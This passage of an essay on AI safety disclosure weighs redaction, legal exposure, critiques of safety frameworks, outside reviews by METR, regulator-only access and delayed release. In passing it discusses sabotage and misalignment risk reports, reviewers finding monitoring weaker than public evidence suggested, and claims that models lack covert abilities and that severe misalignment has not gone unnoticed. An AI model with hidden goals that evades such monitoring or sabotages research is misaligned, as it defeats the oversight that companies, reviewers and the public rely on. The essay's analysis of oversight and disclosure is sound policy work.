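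The public-spirited argument for withholding covers training methods and internal measurements. It doesn't cover a company's thresholds, or the bare conclusion that progress has doubled, which METR was free to publish. Some cases in between are harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, meaning the things that might slow its research down. A competitor could use that analysis to decide where to spend money, but governments would want it to estimate how long they have to prepare. Redacting it deprives the public of something important, even if the company's reason is sincere.

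### Legal exposure and candour

A company that makes a precise written promise may break it in a trivial way. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that neither lapse posed more than minimal risk, and lengthened the testing interval to six months.

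No law penalised those lapses at the time. California can now fine a large developer that violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise "regular" tests and say nothing about the three days. The public would then have a vaguer promise and know less about whether the company had kept it.

Companies do seem to write with the law in mind. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, according to a footnote, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. OpenAI also wrote a second framework for legal purposes. Splitting the documents may protect candour, because engineers can discuss a worry in one without settling its legal meaning. But it also makes it harder for readers to know which document the company will treat as binding.

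But legal exposure hasn't stopped companies from being candid. In February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. One company's behaviour isn't much evidence, though Anthropic had little to gain from the admission. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, which gives companies some reason to admit their failures.

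This objection applies mainly to promises and self-assessments, and lawmakers can weaken it. If every large developer had to state how often it tests its models, none could reduce its exposure by leaving that out. Regulators could also be more lenient with a small lapse that a company reports promptly than with one it hides.

### Documents that reassure too much

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies' safety frameworks make the danger look better understood than it is. They examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the paper in 2025, though the views are the writers' own.

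Part of the critics' method is to add words that companies leave out. Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models, and the critics insert "we believe". Google DeepMind described what it would do for models that "pose" severe risks, and the critics change this to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks. The added words matter because a test shows only the minimum a model is capable of.

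The critics also find a contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that none of the threat models it hadn't examined posed a substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues accept that a company could leave persuasion out if it had good evidence that the risk was small, but not because the risk is poorly understood.

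They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified. A made-up example shows why a list can mislead. Suppose a framework covers four dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and dangers missing from the list add another 5%. If all of these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.95) = 0.087, or about 8.7%.

The four listed dangers account for only about 3.9% by themselves. A reader who assumed the list was complete would underestimate the risk by more than half.

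This is a strong criticism of polished documents, but it does little to justify secrecy. Collman and colleagues could find the gaps only because the frameworks were public, and they want companies to disclose more, including how often their tests miss a dangerous ability and how much residual risk they accept. The criticism does count against publishing a neat list of categories without saying what it leaves out.

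Numbers can also give readers too much reassurance. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Publishing a precise percentage from such a survey would be worse than admitting that the answer is unknown.

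A company may also have good documents but weak controls. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, but Forkast reports that the company got a D+ for existential safety, which concerns controls against catastrophe.

### The middle courses

A company can compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing in four main ways, each of which requires the public to trust a different party.

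| Arrangement | What the public gets | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with an outside reviewer's attestation | A text with gaps, and a statement on whether the gaps matter | The reviewer, and the company to show the reviewer what matters |
| Full disclosure to a regulator only | Often very little | The regulator's skill, security and independence |
| Delayed release | The full text, but later | Whoever sets the date, and whoever oversees the model until then |
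| Public categories with private threat detail | Headings, definitions and rules | The company, unless somebody else checks the detail |

### Redaction with an outside reviewer

Anthropic redacts its published Risk Reports on four main grounds: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It can add other grounds. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a short justification, though it warns that this will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

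The policy requires an outside review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The reviewer may see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer publishes an opinion on whether the redactions are justified and whether they bear on any disagreement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a public or private review of any Risk Report. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so its next report, due by February 2027, may be the first whose redactions require a review.

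METR has already done several reviews, and they show how much the details of a review matter. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see exactly what was withheld from the public.

The reviewers scrutinize what they see. METR agreed with the February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low, but said that the report's evidence didn't establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, supported the conclusion.

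In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August edition. They worked only from the company's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They expect different terms in future, which would be an improvement because a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften criticism.

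A small difference in wording mattered even more in the August report's section on automated research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI in the public version, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

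The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public sentence gave readers no reason to suspect that the figure was so close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

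On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of the pace of research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most informed the assessment's conclusions. METR had reserved the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

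Outsiders can still examine the benchmark results. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis found Anthropic's models improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, while other reasonable assumptions gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, because benchmark scores don't show why models improved, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence about causes. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. This is a good argument for having a second reviewer with the same access, who might reach a different conclusion.

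How much an attestation asks readers to take on trust depends on how important the withheld evidence is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted, so readers can rely mostly on the published text. In November the withheld evidence was important, and METR acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

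That judgement depends in turn on what the company provides. Anthropic gave METR internal training measurements, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but it could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR says the companies it has worked with provide access and computing credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A harsh reviewer could lose these benefits, though this needn't bias a review. Under its policy, Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, but a reviewer who meets both conditions could still want to be invited back.

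Reviewers must be able to keep secrets too, because each organisation that receives a company's secrets gives thieves another place to look. METR (2026) reports in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

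### Disclosure to a regulator only

The EU's AI Office already receives developers' unredacted frameworks. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, wants similar access to METR's assessment. Byrne (2026) answered White's refusal the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but said this didn't rule out giving it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress should also demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

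Byrne's argument is stronger than White's. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. She said she worried that other AI developers would benefit, but a committee of Parliament is not an AI developer. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would prevent a leak and who would help its members interpret the data, but those concerns justify setting conditions rather than refusing.

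Confidential disclosure can also leave the public knowing nothing, which is a serious weakness. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to hide a test result that reveals how to misuse a particular model. It is much harder to see how attackers or rivals would benefit from knowing which risks the government tests for, who decides, and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, the public can't tell whether a review is thorough or just a formality.

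A government may also have its own interests. The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency protects American communications but also collects foreign ones, and a weakness in encryption could help it collect them. The people who need to repair the weakness may want it disclosed sooner than the agency does. It would be safer to give the findings to at least one body whose only job is defence.

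### Delayed release

Delaying publication makes sense for information that becomes less useful to attackers or rivals over time. The best time to publish details of a software flaw is usually soon after users have had time to install a fix, and for a training method it might be when most competitors have already discovered it. A company could also set a deadline in advance so that it can't keep finding reasons to wait, though Anthropic's redaction rules don't include one.

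Delay works badly when outsiders need the information to influence a decision. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to. Brinsa points out that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight may have to happen after the company makes an advance but before it discloses it. A full account published later would be more useful as a historical record than for regulation.

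Anthropic limits this problem somewhat. Its Risk Reports must describe its models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. But the company decides when it has made that determination, so the public has to trust it to start the 30-day period.

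### Public categories with private detail

DeepSeek's published policy summary names its risk domains and release tiers. But according to 凤凰网科技, the safety margin its most capable models need before an open-weight release appears only in internal records.

This protects sensitive detail about how someone might misuse the model, but it hides too much. Suppose the red line were a 5% chance of a severe incident. A model with a residual risk of 1% would have a comfortable margin and one at 4.9% would have almost none, yet both might satisfy the rule, which, as reported, doesn't specify how large the margin has to be. DeepSeek could say whether the residual risk was below half the limit without giving attackers useful information.

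Anthropic's August Risk Report takes a better approach. It sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic redacted some of the supporting material, but readers can still see what the company is trying to prove and ask a reviewer about a particular claim.
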